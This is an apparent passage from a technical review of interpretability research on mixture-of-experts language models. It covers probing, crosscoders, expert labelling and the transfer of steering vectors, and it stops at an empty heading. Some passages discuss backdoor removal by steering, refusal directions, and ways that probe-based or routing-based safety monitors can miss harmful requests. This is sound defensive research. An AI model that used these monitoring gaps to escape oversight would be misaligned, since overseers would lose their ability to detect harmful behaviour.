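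Neighbouring directions in the pentagon are 72 degrees apart and have a dot product of 0.31. Non-neighbouring directions are 144 degrees apart and have a dot product of −0.81. One way to measure a concept's overlap is to add up its squared dot products with the other four, which comes to 1.5. The table shows how the average overlap changes when two experts split the concepts, with two in one expert and three in the other, and only one expert runs at a time.

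| Layer | Neurons running / stored | Average overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Dense, 2 neurons | 2 / 2 | 1.5 |
| Two experts with 2 neurons each, concepts divided | 2 / 4 | 0.3 |
| Dense, 4 neurons | 4 / 4 | 0.25 |
| Two experts with 1 neuron each, concepts divided | 1 / 2 | 1.6 |
| Two experts with 2 neurons each, all concepts in both | 2 / 4 | 1.5 |

In the second row, one expert places its two concepts at right angles, with no overlap. The other places its three concepts 120 degrees apart, with an overlap of 0.5 between each pair. This is a big improvement on the pentagon, but a dense layer with four neurons does slightly better. The gain comes from having four neurons to store concepts in, and the router lets the layer do this with only as much computation as two neurons need.

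Dividing the concepts among experts doesn't help if the total number of neurons stays the same. A one-neuron expert has only two directions, plus and minus, so every concept in it overlaps fully with the others. Keeping only one concept in each expert would eliminate the overlap, but the layer would lose three of the five concepts.

Dividing the concepts between experts also fails if the concepts appear in every combination. When a token contains one concept from each group, the single expert that runs has to represent both or lose one. If this happens often enough, both experts need all five concepts and arrange them in a pentagon again. Every expert also reads from and writes to the same residual stream, so concepts can overlap there even if they don't overlap within any expert.

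### The toy model with experts

Chaudhari, Nuer and Thorstenson (2025), in *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts*, trained networks of this kind that include a router. Each input is a list of $n$ synthetic concepts. A concept is absent with probability $S$ and otherwise has a random strength between 0 and 1. The router selects $k$ of $E$ experts, and each selected expert compresses the whole list into $m$ neurons and reconstructs it as in the formula above. The output $x'$ is the weighted sum of the reconstructions, and training minimises $\sum_i I_i (x_i - x'_i)^2$, where $I_i$ is the importance of concept $i$.

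The first comparison used 20 concepts, each present 10% of the time. A dense model with six neurons represented ten of them, and a sparse model with three two-neuron experts represented eight. Any two concepts could interfere in the dense model, but only concepts in the same expert could interfere in the sparse one.

The researchers then used 100 concepts and kept the total at 20 neurons. They compared a dense model with three sparse ones: 4 experts of five neurons (one running), 10 experts of two neurons (two running) and 20 experts of one neuron (five running). Their measure of superposition was the number of features, or concepts, per dimension:

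$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{e=1}^{E} p_e\,\frac{\|W^e\|_F^2}{m}$$

The squared norm $\|W^e\|_F^2$ roughly counts the concepts that expert $e$ stores, and $p_e$ describes how much the router uses the expert. A result above 1 indicates superposition. Values were highest in the dense model and fell as the number of experts rose. Chaudhari and colleagues conclude that sparser models are more monosemantic, meaning that their concepts overlap less. Herbst and colleagues used single-neuron probes on released models to test a stricter property, that each neuron stands for one concept.

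Routing may reduce neuron sharing by making concepts less rare within an expert. Suppose a concept appears in 1% of tokens and always goes to an expert that handles 10% of them. It then appears in 10% of that expert's tokens, and in toy models, concepts share neurons less when they are more common.

But the experiment doesn't fully support the conclusion. The dense model reconstructed its inputs better at every level of sparsity, with a loss about 0.03 to 0.08 lower, although the gap narrowed with more experts. As with the one-neuron experts in the table, the sparse models' representations are probably tidier partly because they store less. The routing ratio also barely changed, at 0.25, 0.2 and 0.25, so the comparison shows the effect of having more and smaller experts, not of a lower ratio.

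The measure is also ambiguous, because the paper defines $p_e$ both as the probability that the router uses an expert and as the expert's average routing weight. These are the same when one expert runs, but when five run, the weights sum to 1 and the probabilities sum to 5. If the researchers used the weights, dividing by $k$ made the last model look about five times cleaner than it was.

### Why the abrupt changes disappear

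In dense toy models, a small change in the data can completely change how the model stores a concept. If a model has one neuron for two concepts, it can drop one concept, which causes an error whenever that concept appears, or give the two concepts opposite directions, which causes an error only when both appear together. If each concept appears with probability $p$, the expected error from dropping one grows with $p$, and the expected error from sharing the neuron grows with $p^2$. Sharing is therefore better for rare concepts, and the best strategy switches abruptly, in what is called a phase change, where the two expected errors are equal.

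Chaudhari and colleagues looked for phase changes in small models with two or three concepts, one or two neurons per expert, and one expert active at a time. They varied the sparsity of all the concepts together and the relative importance of the last one, trained ten models at each setting and kept the best. Dense models, which have a single expert, showed clear boundaries between phases. With two or three experts, the transitions were mostly gradual, and one expert tended to store the most important concept with little overlap.

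Their explanation is that each expert sees only part of the data, so training can move a few inputs at a time from one expert to another instead of changing the whole model's storage strategy at once. This is plausible, but adding experts also added neurons. Three experts with two neurons each had six neurons for three concepts, so they had little need to share. The sparse models also trained less stably. When concepts were absent roughly 48 to 70% of the time, some of these models showed a mix of strategies with similar losses, which could make a sharp boundary look gradual.

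### Whether experts divide work in ways people understand

Chaudhari and colleagues call an expert specialised if the router sends it inputs with certain concepts and it stores those concepts with relatively little overlap. They trained 100 models, each with 100 concepts and ten experts. When training started from ordinary random weights, 461 of the 1,000 experts stored no concept cleanly and 387 stored exactly one. On average, experts with one clean concept handled 9.6% of all inputs, 18% of inputs that contained their concept and 67% of inputs that contained only that concept.

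When the researchers instead assigned concepts to experts through the router's starting weights, that last figure rose to 100%. In a smaller experiment with random assignments, each expert specialised in the most important of the concepts it started with. The definition also assumes that one expert runs per token, and the paper warns that it may not hold when several run, as they do in Mixtral and DeepSeek-V3.

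The role of the starting weights bears on an earlier forum debate about whether MoE transformers are easier to interpret than dense ones. Supporters argued that for some tasks, knowing which expert runs and when might be enough to understand roughly what a model is doing. One critic replied that training only lowers the loss, so it doesn't favor dividing work in ways people understand. People had hoped for the same benefit from attention, which is already split into parallel heads, but studying the heads separately had brought little success. Another participant pointed out that a single expert still has hundreds or thousands of neurons, and that nobody could fully interpret dense models of that size either.

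The toy results only partly answer this objection. They suggest that training can favor experts that separate concepts, because separation reduces interference. But a random grouping of concepts can reduce interference as well as a meaningful one, and in the toy model the grouping depended heavily on the starting weights. Mixtral's routers also support the critic, since they assigned biology abstracts and philosophy articles to experts in almost the same way. The critic's point about size is somewhat weaker now that models have 128 or 256 experts per layer, although each of Mixtral's experts has 14,336 neurons.

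### What the toy models leave out

The synthetic concepts appear independently, while real concepts occur in groups. A router that sends chemistry text to one expert brings together concepts that are often active at the same time, which is when overlap causes the most interference. The expert might learn to store these concepts separately or to drop the rarer ones, but data with independent concepts can't show which.

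The toy model also has no attention, and its router receives a list of separate concepts as input. A real router receives the residual stream, where attention has already mixed in information from other tokens and the concepts overlap. If two concepts have similar directions there, the router may be unable to send them to different experts.

Load balancing limits specialisation further. If ten experts must each take a tenth of the tokens, a concept that appears in 30% of tokens must be spread across at least three experts. Chaudhari and colleagues used a balancing penalty in their phase-change experiments, but their paper is inconsistent about whether they used one in their superposition experiments.

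Finally, the toy models learn only to reconstruct their inputs. A language model learns to refuse harmful requests largely in post-training, which adjusts a network whose experts are already organised. That training could concentrate refusal in a few experts, spread it over many or change the routing, and the toy models give no reason to expect one over the others.

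## Measuring dense and sparse models with the same probes

The toy models predict that concepts overlap less inside experts than in a dense layer. Herbst and colleagues (ICML 2026) looked for this difference in released language models by applying one kind of probe to six dense models and six sparse ones. Their study is one of the few direct tests of whether findings about neurons in dense models hold in sparse models.

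### Probes limited to a few neurons

A k-sparse probe can use only $k$ neurons, so lowering $k$ shows how concentrated a concept is. The neurons here are the entries of the vector $h$ inside a feed-forward network or expert, before the last matrix maps it back to the residual stream. For each neuron $j$, Herbst and colleagues compared the average activation on tokens that have the concept ($y = 1$) and tokens that don't ($y = 0$):

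$$a_j = \left|\,\mathbb{E}[h_j \mid y=1] - \mathbb{E}[h_j \mid y=0]\,\right|$$

They kept the $k$ neurons with the largest differences, for values of $k$ from 1 to 64, and fitted a linear classifier to those neurons alone. They measured success with the F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of flagged tokens that have the concept) and recall (the share of tokens with the concept that the probe flags).

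Suppose a network represents "inside a superscript" as a pattern across 30 neurons that also take part in other concepts. Each neuron fires on many unrelated tokens, so a probe that uses only one neuron ($k = 1$) does badly, and probes improve as $k$ grows. If the network instead has a neuron just for superscripts, a probe does almost as well with that neuron as with 64. A high score at $k = 1$ therefore suggests a monosemantic neuron but doesn't prove it, because the probe only has to separate the concept from the other tokens in the sample. A probe on a neuron that responds to both superscripts and recipes would get a perfect score if the sample contained no recipes.

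The 58 concepts were 16 parts of speech, 12 features of LaTeX (a language for typesetting mathematics), 20 features of computer code and 10 properties of text, such as containing a digit. Simple search rules can find most of them. None is close to the concepts a safety monitor needs to detect, such as deception or harmful intent.

### Results for twelve models

For each concept, Herbst and colleagues collected 5,000 tokens, half of them with the concept. They reported each model's best probe from any layer or, in the sparse models, any expert. They mostly compared models with similar numbers of active parameters.

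The sparse models did better on nearly every concept in all four categories. The gap was largest at $k = 1$, where experts were often close to their best possible score and dense models were well short of theirs. Dense models also failed almost completely on some concepts, which was rare in the sparse models.

To check whether the sparse models were just benefiting from more total parameters, Herbst and colleagues compared OLMoE-1B-7B with the dense OLMo-7B, which has a similar number of parameters but uses seven times as many per token. The sparse model still did clearly better. Among the sparse models, Mixtral (routing ratio 0.25) scored noticeably lower than Qwen3-30B-A3B (about 0.06) but still beat the dense models. Herbst and colleagues conclude that the industry's move towards using a smaller share of experts at once is making AI more transparent by design.

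### How the search and the router affect the scores

Part of this advantage could come from choosing the best probe from a larger set. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, the search covers 6,144 experts (48 layers × 128 experts per layer). In Qwen3-4B, a dense model with a similar number of active parameters, it covers 36 layers. The best of 6,144 noisy scores will usually be higher than the best of 36, even if the probes are equally good.

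The experts' scores are also noisier, because each probe was trained and tested only on the tokens that the router sent to its expert. An average expert in Qwen3-30B-A3B receives one token in sixteen, or about 310 of the 5,000. Holding out a quarter for testing leaves 78 test tokens, compared with 1,250 for a dense layer. If every probe in both models were really 80% accurate, chance alone would raise the best dense probe's score to about 82% and the best expert probe's to about 95%. This calculation assumes that the scores are independent, but they are partly correlated, so the inflation is probably smaller.

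The trend with the routing ratio has the same problem, because the sparser models in the study also had more experts to search, and usually smaller ones.

| Model | Routing ratio | Networks searched | Neurons in each |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-7B | dense | 32 | 11,008 |
| Qwen3-4B | dense | 36 | 9,728 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 0.25 | 256 | 14,336 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.125 | 768 | 2,880 |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 0.125 | 1,024 | 1,024 |
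| ERNIE-4.5-21B-A3B | 0.09 | up to 1,848 | 1,536 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 0.06 | up to 3,055 | 1,536 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.06 | 6,144 | 768 |

Mixtral's position at the end of the trend is also hard to interpret. *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs* (Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick, 2026) attributes Mixtral's unspecialised experts to sparse upcycling, in which developers start the experts as copies of a network from a trained dense model. If this is right, Mixtral's low score may have more to do with its training than with its routing ratio.

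Sending the probes only routed tokens causes a further problem. Half of the original tokens have the concept, but the share may be very different among those that reach a particular expert. If that share is $p$, a probe that always answers "yes" has a precision of $p$ and a recall of 1, so

$$F_1 = \frac{2p}{1+p}$$

This is 0.67 when $p$ is 0.5 and 0.95 when $p$ is 0.9. A useless neuron could therefore get an excellent score in an expert that mostly receives superscripts, because the router has already done the classifying. A search for the best expert would tend to pick such cases.

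Herbst and colleagues acknowledge that the router acts as a coarse filter, but they report neither the class balance after filtering nor any correction for the number of networks searched. They tested the probes on held-out tokens but don't describe a separate set for choosing the best expert. The OLMo comparison controls for total parameters but doesn't solve these problems, since the sparse model has 1,024 networks to search, compared with 32 in the dense one. The sparse model also has about three times as many neurons, and in the toy models extra neurons alone reduced overlap.

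In a later study, *Explaining the Roles of Experts in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs for Personalization*, Islam, Atanasova and Augenstein (2026) probed for 20 concepts about how a user wants to be answered, such as formally or casually. They removed the problem of class balance by using balanced accuracy, which averages the accuracy on the two classes, so a probe that always answers "yes" scores only 0.5. The sparse models still beat dense models with similar active parameters, including at $k = 1$. Luck should also matter less with about 50,000 tokens per class, although the tokens came from only about 100 queries, so many were closely related. But Islam and colleagues also picked the best expert using the test data.

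Sparse models therefore probably contain some neurons that isolate a concept better than any neuron in a comparable dense model. It remains open whether a typical expert neuron isolates concepts better than a typical dense neuron, because both studies report only their best neurons. Choosing the expert on one set of tokens and scoring it on another would remove most of the luck from its score. Running the dense probe on the tokens routed to that expert would show how much of the score comes from the router.

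### A shared dictionary for two models

Probes can only find concepts that a researcher thinks to look for. A crosscoder is a sparse autoencoder that covers two models at once and finds features without labels. For each token, it computes a single list of feature strengths $f_i$ and uses that list to reconstruct the activations of both models, with a separate direction for each feature in each model:

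$$\hat{x}^{\,m} = \sum_i f_i(x)\, W_i^{m}, \qquad m \in \{\text{MoE}, \text{dense}\}$$

If only the dense model uses feature $i$, training shrinks the direction $W_i^{\text{MoE}}$ towards zero. The relative lengths of the two directions then show which model the feature belongs to:

$$\Delta_i = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{\|W_i^{\text{dense}}\| - \|W_i^{\text{MoE}}\|}{\max(\|W_i^{\text{dense}}\|, \|W_i^{\text{MoE}}\|)} + 1\right)$$

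The result is 0 for a feature found only in the sparse model, 1 for a feature found only in the dense model, and 0.5 for a feature with equal lengths in both. For example, lengths of 1 in the dense model and 0.25 in the sparse model give 0.875.

Chaudhari, Hundia and Gulati (2026), in *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models*, applied this method to a much more closely matched pair than any of the released models. They trained a dense and a sparse model, each with five layers and the same number of active parameters, on the same billion tokens, divided equally between scientific papers, code and simple English stories. A crosscoder trained on the output of the third layer explained about 87% of the variance in the activations. They classed the 910 features that scored below 0.3 as belonging to the sparse model, the 3,226 that scored above 0.7 as belonging to the dense model,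 and the other 18,940 as shared.

Chaudhari and colleagues conclude that the sparse model learned fewer but more specific features. The counts support "fewer", at least for this pair of models, but the evidence for "more specific" is weak. A specific feature, such as one for chemical formulas, should be active less often than a general one, such as one for scientific writing. But sparse-only features were active more often than shared ones, and dense-only features less often, which suggests, if anything, that the sparse model's features were less specific. Chaudhari and colleagues did not check what the features represented and recommend this as future work.

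The count of 18,940 shared features is also uncertain, because it partly reflects how many features the researchers chose to reserve as shared. A standard crosscoder had classed many features as shared even though their directions in the two models were almost unrelated. Chaudhari and colleagues took this as a sign that it overestimated the overlap, so they forced each reserved feature to have the same direction in both models. But because the models were trained separately, even a concept that both models represent would normally have unrelated directions in them. The paper also doesn't give the number of experts, so readers can't relate the result to a routing ratio.

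Crosscoders are better justified for comparing a model with a fine-tuned version of itself, because the two start with the same coordinates. Islam and colleagues made this comparison after training models to follow user preferences. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, 157 of 65,536 features belonged almost entirely to the fine-tuned version. In the OLMo and Qwen families, such features explained less of the original model's activations in the sparse model than in the dense one, which suggests a cleaner separation between the original features and those added by fine-tuning. Mixtral, however, did worse on this measure than its dense counterpart, Llama 2 13B.

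### Labelling whole experts

If an expert's neurons are fairly clean and the router sends it related tokens, a researcher might be able to describe the whole expert in a sentence. This would take much less compute than training a sparse autoencoder for every layer. Herbst and colleagues tried it on all the experts in 14 layers of OLMoE, ERNIE and Qwen3-30B-A3B. An expert can run without contributing much, so they ranked passages by the size of the vector the expert added to the residual stream, $g_i(x)\,\|E_i(x)\|$. A language model read 20 of the highest-ranked passages and the words the expert made more likely, then wrote a one-sentence label. A second language model used the label to judge 20 new passages, ten in which the expert was highly active and ten from other experts in the layer.

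Most labels had an F1 score above 0.8. One OLMoE expert closes brackets in LaTeX, for example, and another supplies the vocabulary of role-playing games. The labels that failed were mostly too narrow. One scored 0.18 because it described verbs of "achievement and overcoming", but the expert also handled ordinary verbs such as "pull" and "call".

These scores are less impressive than they look, because with ten passages of each kind, a judge that always answers "active" scores 0.67. *RouterInterp* (Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde, 2026) makes this point and repeats the labelling under harder conditions, with 15 passages in which the expert ran and 85 in which it didn't, and without restricting the test to passages where the expert was most active. The labels scored 0.38 on gpt-oss-20b and 0.31 on OLMoE. Listing the 100 tokens that most often went to each expert scored 0.30 and 0.34, respectively.

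The two sets of scores aren't directly comparable, since the second judge also had stricter instructions and Lasy and colleagues were promoting their own method. But a label based on the inputs an expert responds to most strongly seems to describe its behavior on other inputs much less well. This matters for safety because someone who disables a "role-playing games" expert might also remove other abilities.

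Herbst and colleagues also used the labels to write new test sentences for 30 OLMoE experts. The intended expert usually ran and was among the eight largest contributors to the target word. But only eight experts run per token, so a top-eight ranking shows little more than that the router selected the expert. The same experts did not run on 80% of the sentences meant for other experts, but a randomly chosen expert would not run 87.5% of the time.

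### What experts specialise in

Herbst and colleagues argue that experts do narrow tasks, such as closing brackets, rather than covering broad subjects or reacting to particular tokens. Besides the labels, they sorted the vocabulary into between 10 and 5,000 clusters and measured how far the words each expert promotes differ from the layer's average. For the expert that closes brackets, the difference rose from 0.05 with 10 clusters to 0.35 with 5,000, which they read as a sign of a narrow task. But splitting a cluster into smaller ones can never reduce this measure, so some of the rise is automatic.

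Lasy and colleagues think each expert has many unrelated specialities. For each expert, they used sparse autoencoders to find the 20 features that best predicted when the router would select it, then grouped the features from all experts into about 50 clusters by meaning. An expert that specialised in one subject should have all 20 features in one cluster, while 20 random features would fall into about 17. On average, an expert's features fell into 11.3 clusters in gpt-oss-20b and 10.8 in OLMoE. One expert responded both to instructions in C code and to herbs and spices.

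They suggest that unrelated concepts can share an expert with little interference. They also suggest that load balancing may force tokens on the same subject into different experts, especially if each training batch covers few subjects.

Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SAE Interprets MoE*, offer a way to reconcile these results. They trained sparse autoencoders on the combined output of the experts in three layers of Qwen3-30B-A3B. Because that output is a weighted sum, the strength of an active feature $i$ splits exactly into one contribution per expert:

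$$f_i = \sum_{j} g_j\, (w_i \cdot u_j) + b_i$$

Here $u_j$ is the output of expert $j$, $g_j$ is its routing weight, and $w_i$ and $b_i$ are the autoencoder's weights for the feature. In layer 30, the expert that contributed most to a feature supplied 51% of its positive contributions on average, although the highest routing weight averaged only 23%. Zhuo and colleagues call an expert dominant for a feature if it supplies at least a fifth of the contributions across a large body of text. Between 57% and 62% of features in the three layers had exactly one dominant expert.

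A feature usually has one main expert, which it shares with many other features. With about a million features and 128 experts, each expert in layer 30 is the only dominant one for about 5,000 features on average. Zhuo and colleagues found recognisable themes in these sets, including Java code, front-end web code, and geography and weather. An expert with a main theme can still handle many other topics. Its neurons could be monosemantic while the expert as a whole is not, since one neuron might handle C code and another spices.

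Wang and colleagues question whether the themes are a property of the experts. Similar vectors get similar router scores, so on this view experts appear to specialise in a subject only because the model already represents texts on that subject similarly. The patterns can also be hard to interpret. They ran solutions to 30 competition problems, written by many different reasoning models, through three sparse models. Solutions to the same problem by two different reasoning models shared about 60% of their most-used experts, which was no more overlap than between one reasoning model's solutions to different problems. The reasoning model's style apparently affected routing as much as the mathematics did.

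*Beyond Geometric Complementarity* (2026) found that, in six sparse models, the directions associated with different experts were about as far apart as those within a single expert. This also gives little support to the idea that experts have clearly separate roles.

*Polysemantic Experts, Monosemantic Paths* (Ye, Yuan and Sharkey, 2026) proposes looking at sequences of experts. It splits each token's vector into a part that affects the router's scores and a part at right angles to it that does not. In gpt-oss-20b, the first part has at most 32 of the 2,880 dimensions, one for each expert. Across six sparse models, information about language, token identity and position was mostly in the second part. That would explain why studies that compare routing with such properties find only weak patterns.

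Ye and colleagues then grouped about 10 million English, Chinese and Spanish tokens by their path, meaning the top-scoring expert in each of nine middle layers of gpt-oss-20b. Tokens with the same path often had related meanings, such as the English and Chinese words for "overseas". In Qwen3-30B-A3B, a colon took different paths in a time of day and in a line of code. But nine layers of 32 experts allow 35 trillion paths, and dividing tokens that finely would tend to produce coherent groups anyway.

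A more informative test clustered tokens by each part of the vector separately. Nearly all the clusters were interpretable, but samples of ten tokens contained 4.3 different tokens on average in clusters from the router's part and 1.1 in clusters from the other part. This is good evidence that the router's part groups tokens by something more abstract than spelling. Finding out whether changing a path changes the model's behaviour in the expected way requires a causal test.

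Overall, the evidence favours the view that experts have many roles, loosely organised around themes. Wang and colleagues' explanation of how a router comes to group tokens is compatible with any of these accounts of what the groups contain. The case for paths is promising but rests on more limited evidence.

### Which tools and conclusions carry over

Of the tools developed on dense models, sparse autoencoders have the best evidence of working on sparse ones. Zhuo et al. and Lasy et al. used essentially the standard method to obtain interpretable features from Qwen3-30B-A3B, gpt-oss-20b and OLMoE. A laboratory would still have to check the autoencoders' quality at each layer. In gpt-oss-20b, Lasy et al.'s autoencoders failed to explain about a fifth of the variance at layer 16, where their features also predicted routing worst.

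Crosscoders look useful for comparing a sparse model before and after fine-tuning, but not yet for deciding which features a dense and a sparse model share. K-sparse probing also works on sparse models if the researcher corrects for the number of experts searched and for the router's filtering.

Conclusions about neurons should be applied only to the model that produced them. A concept spread over 30 neurons in Qwen3-8B might be detectable from a single neuron in a sparse model, but only when the expert containing that neuron runs. Suppose the router sends 40% of the tokens in weapon requests to one expert, and a neuron in that expert recognises 95% of the tokens sent there. An alarm on that neuron would catch only 38% of the tokens in those requests. A probe on the residual stream would avoid this problem.

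Shared experts may be closer to dense layers. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) traced which neurons contributed to particular outputs in two sparse Qwen models and found that the important neurons in the shared expert were largely polysemantic. The evidence is only a few examples inspected by hand, but it is a reason to doubt Herbst and colleagues' expectation that their result will extend to DeepSeek-V3, which has a shared expert.

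Using the routing itself as a monitor is even riskier. Wang and colleagues found that the later layers of gpt-oss-20b used the same experts to read a difficult exam question and a passage about the history of Wimbledon. The routing diverged only once the model began to answer the question. A monitor that checked those layers before the model started responding could miss the difference between a harmful request and a harmless one.

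## Steering experiments across models and inside sparse ones

Steering experiments can show whether a model uses the information that a probe finds, because the researcher changes something inside the model and measures the effect on its output. Researchers can also test transfer directly by translating a steering vector from one model into another model's coordinates and checking whether it has the same effect.

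### Translating a steering vector

The simplest translation uses the unembedding matrix, which holds one vector for each token in the vocabulary. A model scores each possible next token by taking the dot product of that token's vector with the final state of the residual stream. Models in one family usually share a vocabulary, so every token has a vector in both models. Lee, Weber and colleagues (2025), in *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings*, took 100,000 tokens and found the matrix $A$ that minimises

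$$\sum_i \lVert A\,u_i^{S} - u_i^{T} \rVert^2$$

where $u_i^S$ and $u_i^T$ are the vectors for token $i$ in the source and target models. This is an ordinary least-squares fit, and it doesn't require running either model. A steering vector $v$ from the source becomes $Av$ in the target. The method relies on the fact that adding a token's vector to the final state makes that token more likely. Since each layer adds to the residual stream instead of replacing it, a vector inserted earlier can still have some of this effect at the end.

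Lee and colleagues moved steering vectors for seven behaviours, including sycophancy, refusal and willingness to accept changed goals, from Llama 3 models with 1 and 3 billion parameters to one with 8 billion. They measured how likely the larger model was to choose the answer that showed the behaviour on questions with two possible answers. As they increased the vector's strength, this likelihood mostly followed a similar curve to the one produced by the larger model's own vector. They give these curves but no overall success rate. They found that token vectors matched poorly across sizes in Gemma 2, and they demonstrated steering only in Llama 3 and GPT-2.

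Oozeer and colleagues (2025) instead trained a small two-layer network to translate one model's activations into another's. *Position* (Upadhyay, Bandi and colleagues, 2025) summarises the results. The source was a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters and a planted backdoor, a hidden behaviour set off by a particular trigger. A steering vector almost eliminated the behaviour in that model. The translated vector cut the trigger's success rate from about 100% to under 5% in a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters and a Llama model with 3 billion. These results were within two percentage points of what those models' own vectors achieved.

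This summary isn't neutral. Oozeer co-wrote it, and it argues for requiring laboratories to release small public counterparts of their models, a policy that depends on findings transferring from the small models to the larger ones. The summary also describes Lee and colleagues' token vectors as nearly identical in shape in models from 1 to 70 billion parameters, without mentioning Gemma 2.

Both kinds of map take little compute, but it is less clear how far they should work. In *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis*, Bello, Das and colleagues (2025) propose that a linear map plus a constant connects two models' activations if the models share a tokenizer and training data. They used such a map to steer a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model with vectors from a 2-billion-parameter one. A laboratory that wants to reuse outside research would need the maps to work without those shared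 conditions.

### A test on 110 pairs of models

Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific*, tested this on 11 dense models from five families, with 1 to 72 billion parameters. For every ordered pair, they ran the same unlabelled prompts through both models and fitted a linear map from one residual stream to the other. They then translated three tools: a refusal direction, a direction that scores answers for correctness, and a probe for whether a review is positive. For the first two, they reported the share of the target's own effect that the translated tool recovered:

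$$R = \frac{E_{\text{carried}} - E_0}{E_{\text{native}} - E_0}$$

Here $E_0$ is the result without any tool. For example, if a model normally refuses 2% of harmless prompts, 82% with its own refusal direction and 42% with a translated one, the recovery is 50%. The results depended heavily on which prompts the researchers used to fit the map.

| Prompts used to fit the map | Refusal recovered | ARC gain recovered | TruthfulQA gain recovered | Sentiment accuracy |
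|---|---|---|---|---|
| General questions | 54% | 16% | 77% | 81.7% |
| General questions plus prompts like the tool's own | 102% | 88% | 98% | 89.6% |
| School mathematics only | 2% | −66% | 15% | 57.5% |
| No map (random direction) | 1% | −150% | −6% | 52.2% |

ARC is a set of science questions, and TruthfulQA is a set of questions people often get wrong. Negative values mean that the model chose worse with the tool than without it. The target models' own sentiment probes averaged 89.5%.

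Armstrong and colleagues explain the pattern by coverage. A linear map learns nothing about directions in which its training data don't vary. Let the rows of $X$ be the source activations used to fit the map, after subtracting their average, let $\delta$ be the tool's direction and let $\lambda$ be the penalty that keeps the map's weights small. The coverage score is

$$c = \frac{\lVert \delta\,(X^\top X + \lambda I)^{-1} X^\top X \rVert}{\lVert \delta \rVert}$$

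Along a principal direction in which the activations have a total squared spread of $s$, the expression keeps $s/(s+\lambda)$ of the tool. If half of the tool's squared length lies where $s$ is very large and half where it is almost zero, $c$ is $\sqrt{0.5}$, or 0.71. The score needs no labels, and it tracked recovery across more than 16,000 runs. It also explains the poor result on ARC: the general questions included 600 from ARC, but without answers, and the correctness direction is applied to a question followed by a possible answer.

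The 102% for refusal is less surprising given that the refusal direction is the difference between a model's average activations on harmful and harmless prompts. A map fitted to prompts of both kinds already captures roughly where the two groups lie in the target model, so the translated direction should come out close to the target's own. As Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge, someone with those prompts could compute the direction in the target directly. The 54% from general questions is a harder test and probably a better measure of how closely the models' coordinates correspond. Translation is more useful for correctness and sentiment, where it saves having to label data for the new model.

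Model size made little difference once the map had suitable prompts. Steering a 70-billion-parameter Llama model from a 1-billion-parameter one produced 101% of the native effect, and steering in the other direction produced 96%.

Another experiment suggests that the map can be simpler still. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, Murphy and Brostow (2026) computed, for each word, the direction that most increases a model's tendency to produce it. For each of 56 pairs of dense models from different families, with roughly 1 to 13 billion parameters, they fitted a rotation between the two models on 6,000 words and tested it on 300 others. A rotation preserves angles, so it can work only if both models arrange words similarly. They then compared the side effects of steering, such as how much steering towards "dog" also raised "puppy". In late layers, the side effects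 of the rotated vector had a rank correlation of 0.72 with those of the target model's own vector, compared with 0.78 for the best linear map. The 92% recovery they report is therefore relative to the best linear map, not to the target model's own effect. The experiment also used single words, which are much simpler than anything a safety monitor looks for.

Other attempts have gone less well. Armstrong and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Syed in which a translated misalignment direction changed behaviour across four model families, but random directions changed it about as much. Without that comparison, the result would have looked like successful transfer. *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents* (2026) reports a test by Agarwal on 20 pairs of models, in which the success rate was 71.0% with translated vectors, 68.0% with the models' own vectors and 65.7% at baseline. The models' own vectors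 raised the success rate by only 2.3 percentage points, so there was little effect to transfer.

### How far these models are from a sparse frontier system

All 11 of Armstrong and colleagues' models are dense, as are the language models that Lee and colleagues, Bello and colleagues, and Murphy and Brostow steered. The largest of these models has 72 billion parameters. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has about 22 times as many in total but uses fewer than 72 billion for each token. Researchers have therefore already tested transfer on a model that uses as much computation per token as a large sparse system, but not on one with hundreds of experts per layer and a router that chooses between them.

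A researcher could fit the same kind of map to a sparse model's residual stream, since the mathematics doesn't require a dense model. The difficulty comes in adding the translated vector, because the router also receives the changed activations.

### How an added vector changes the routing

Let $h$ be the vector that enters a router and $W$ the router's matrix, with one row per expert. The scores are $Wh$. If a researcher adds a steering vector $u$, they become

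$$W(h + u) = Wh + Wu$$

so each expert's score shifts by its entry in $Wu$. Suppose a router selects two experts and the top three scores are 2.0, 1.0 and 0.9. A vector that lowers the second by 0.1 and raises the third by 0.1 reverses their order, and a different network now processes the token. The researcher meant to adjust a representation and has also replaced part of the computation. The changed output then passes to the next layer, where it can alter the routing again.

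Zhang, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *RARE*, prevent this by removing the part of the steering vector that the router can detect. If the columns of $Q$ are perpendicular unit vectors that span the rows of $W$, the vector they add is

$$u' = (I - QQ^\top)\,u$$

and $Wu' = 0$, so the scores at that layer stay exactly the same. The router in gpt-oss-20b reads so few dimensions that a random vector would lose only about 1% of its squared length, although a steering vector could lose more if it overlaps with what the router reads. To protect later layers, Zhang and colleagues first run the model without steering and record what each router receives. During the steered run, they restore the part that the router can detect in selected layers. This makes the method more expensive, because it needs a second pass through the model.

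They tested the method on six open sparse models, including Mixtral, Qwen3-30B-A3B and gpt-oss-20b. Average accuracy on TruthfulQA was 41.0% without steering, 42.2% with a standard steering method from dense models and 58.6% with theirs. But their method also computes the steering vector in a more elaborate way. With a plain difference of averages and the same protection for the routing, accuracy was 46.5%, so most of the improvement seems to come from the better vector. Zhang and colleagues provide stronger evidence that routing matters. They applied four existing steering methods to Mixtral with and without the model's original routing, and keeping the original routing raised the average success rate from 9.5% to 51.8%.

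Using steering to change facts had severe side effects. After the edit, the models preferred the new, false answer in 96.3% of cases, up from 16.8%, but their accuracy on neighbouring facts fell from 85.0% to 22.9%. Keeping the routing intact is therefore not enough to confine an edit to its target.

Zhang and colleagues also found that routing differed less between refusing and complying with the same request than between requests about different subjects, so routing statistics are unlikely to locate a refusal signal reliably. This fits their view that the router responds mainly to the subject of a text, while the model's behaviour depends more on the activations that the chosen experts process. It is another reason not to use routing alone as a safety monitor.

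### Forcing tokens onto an expert path

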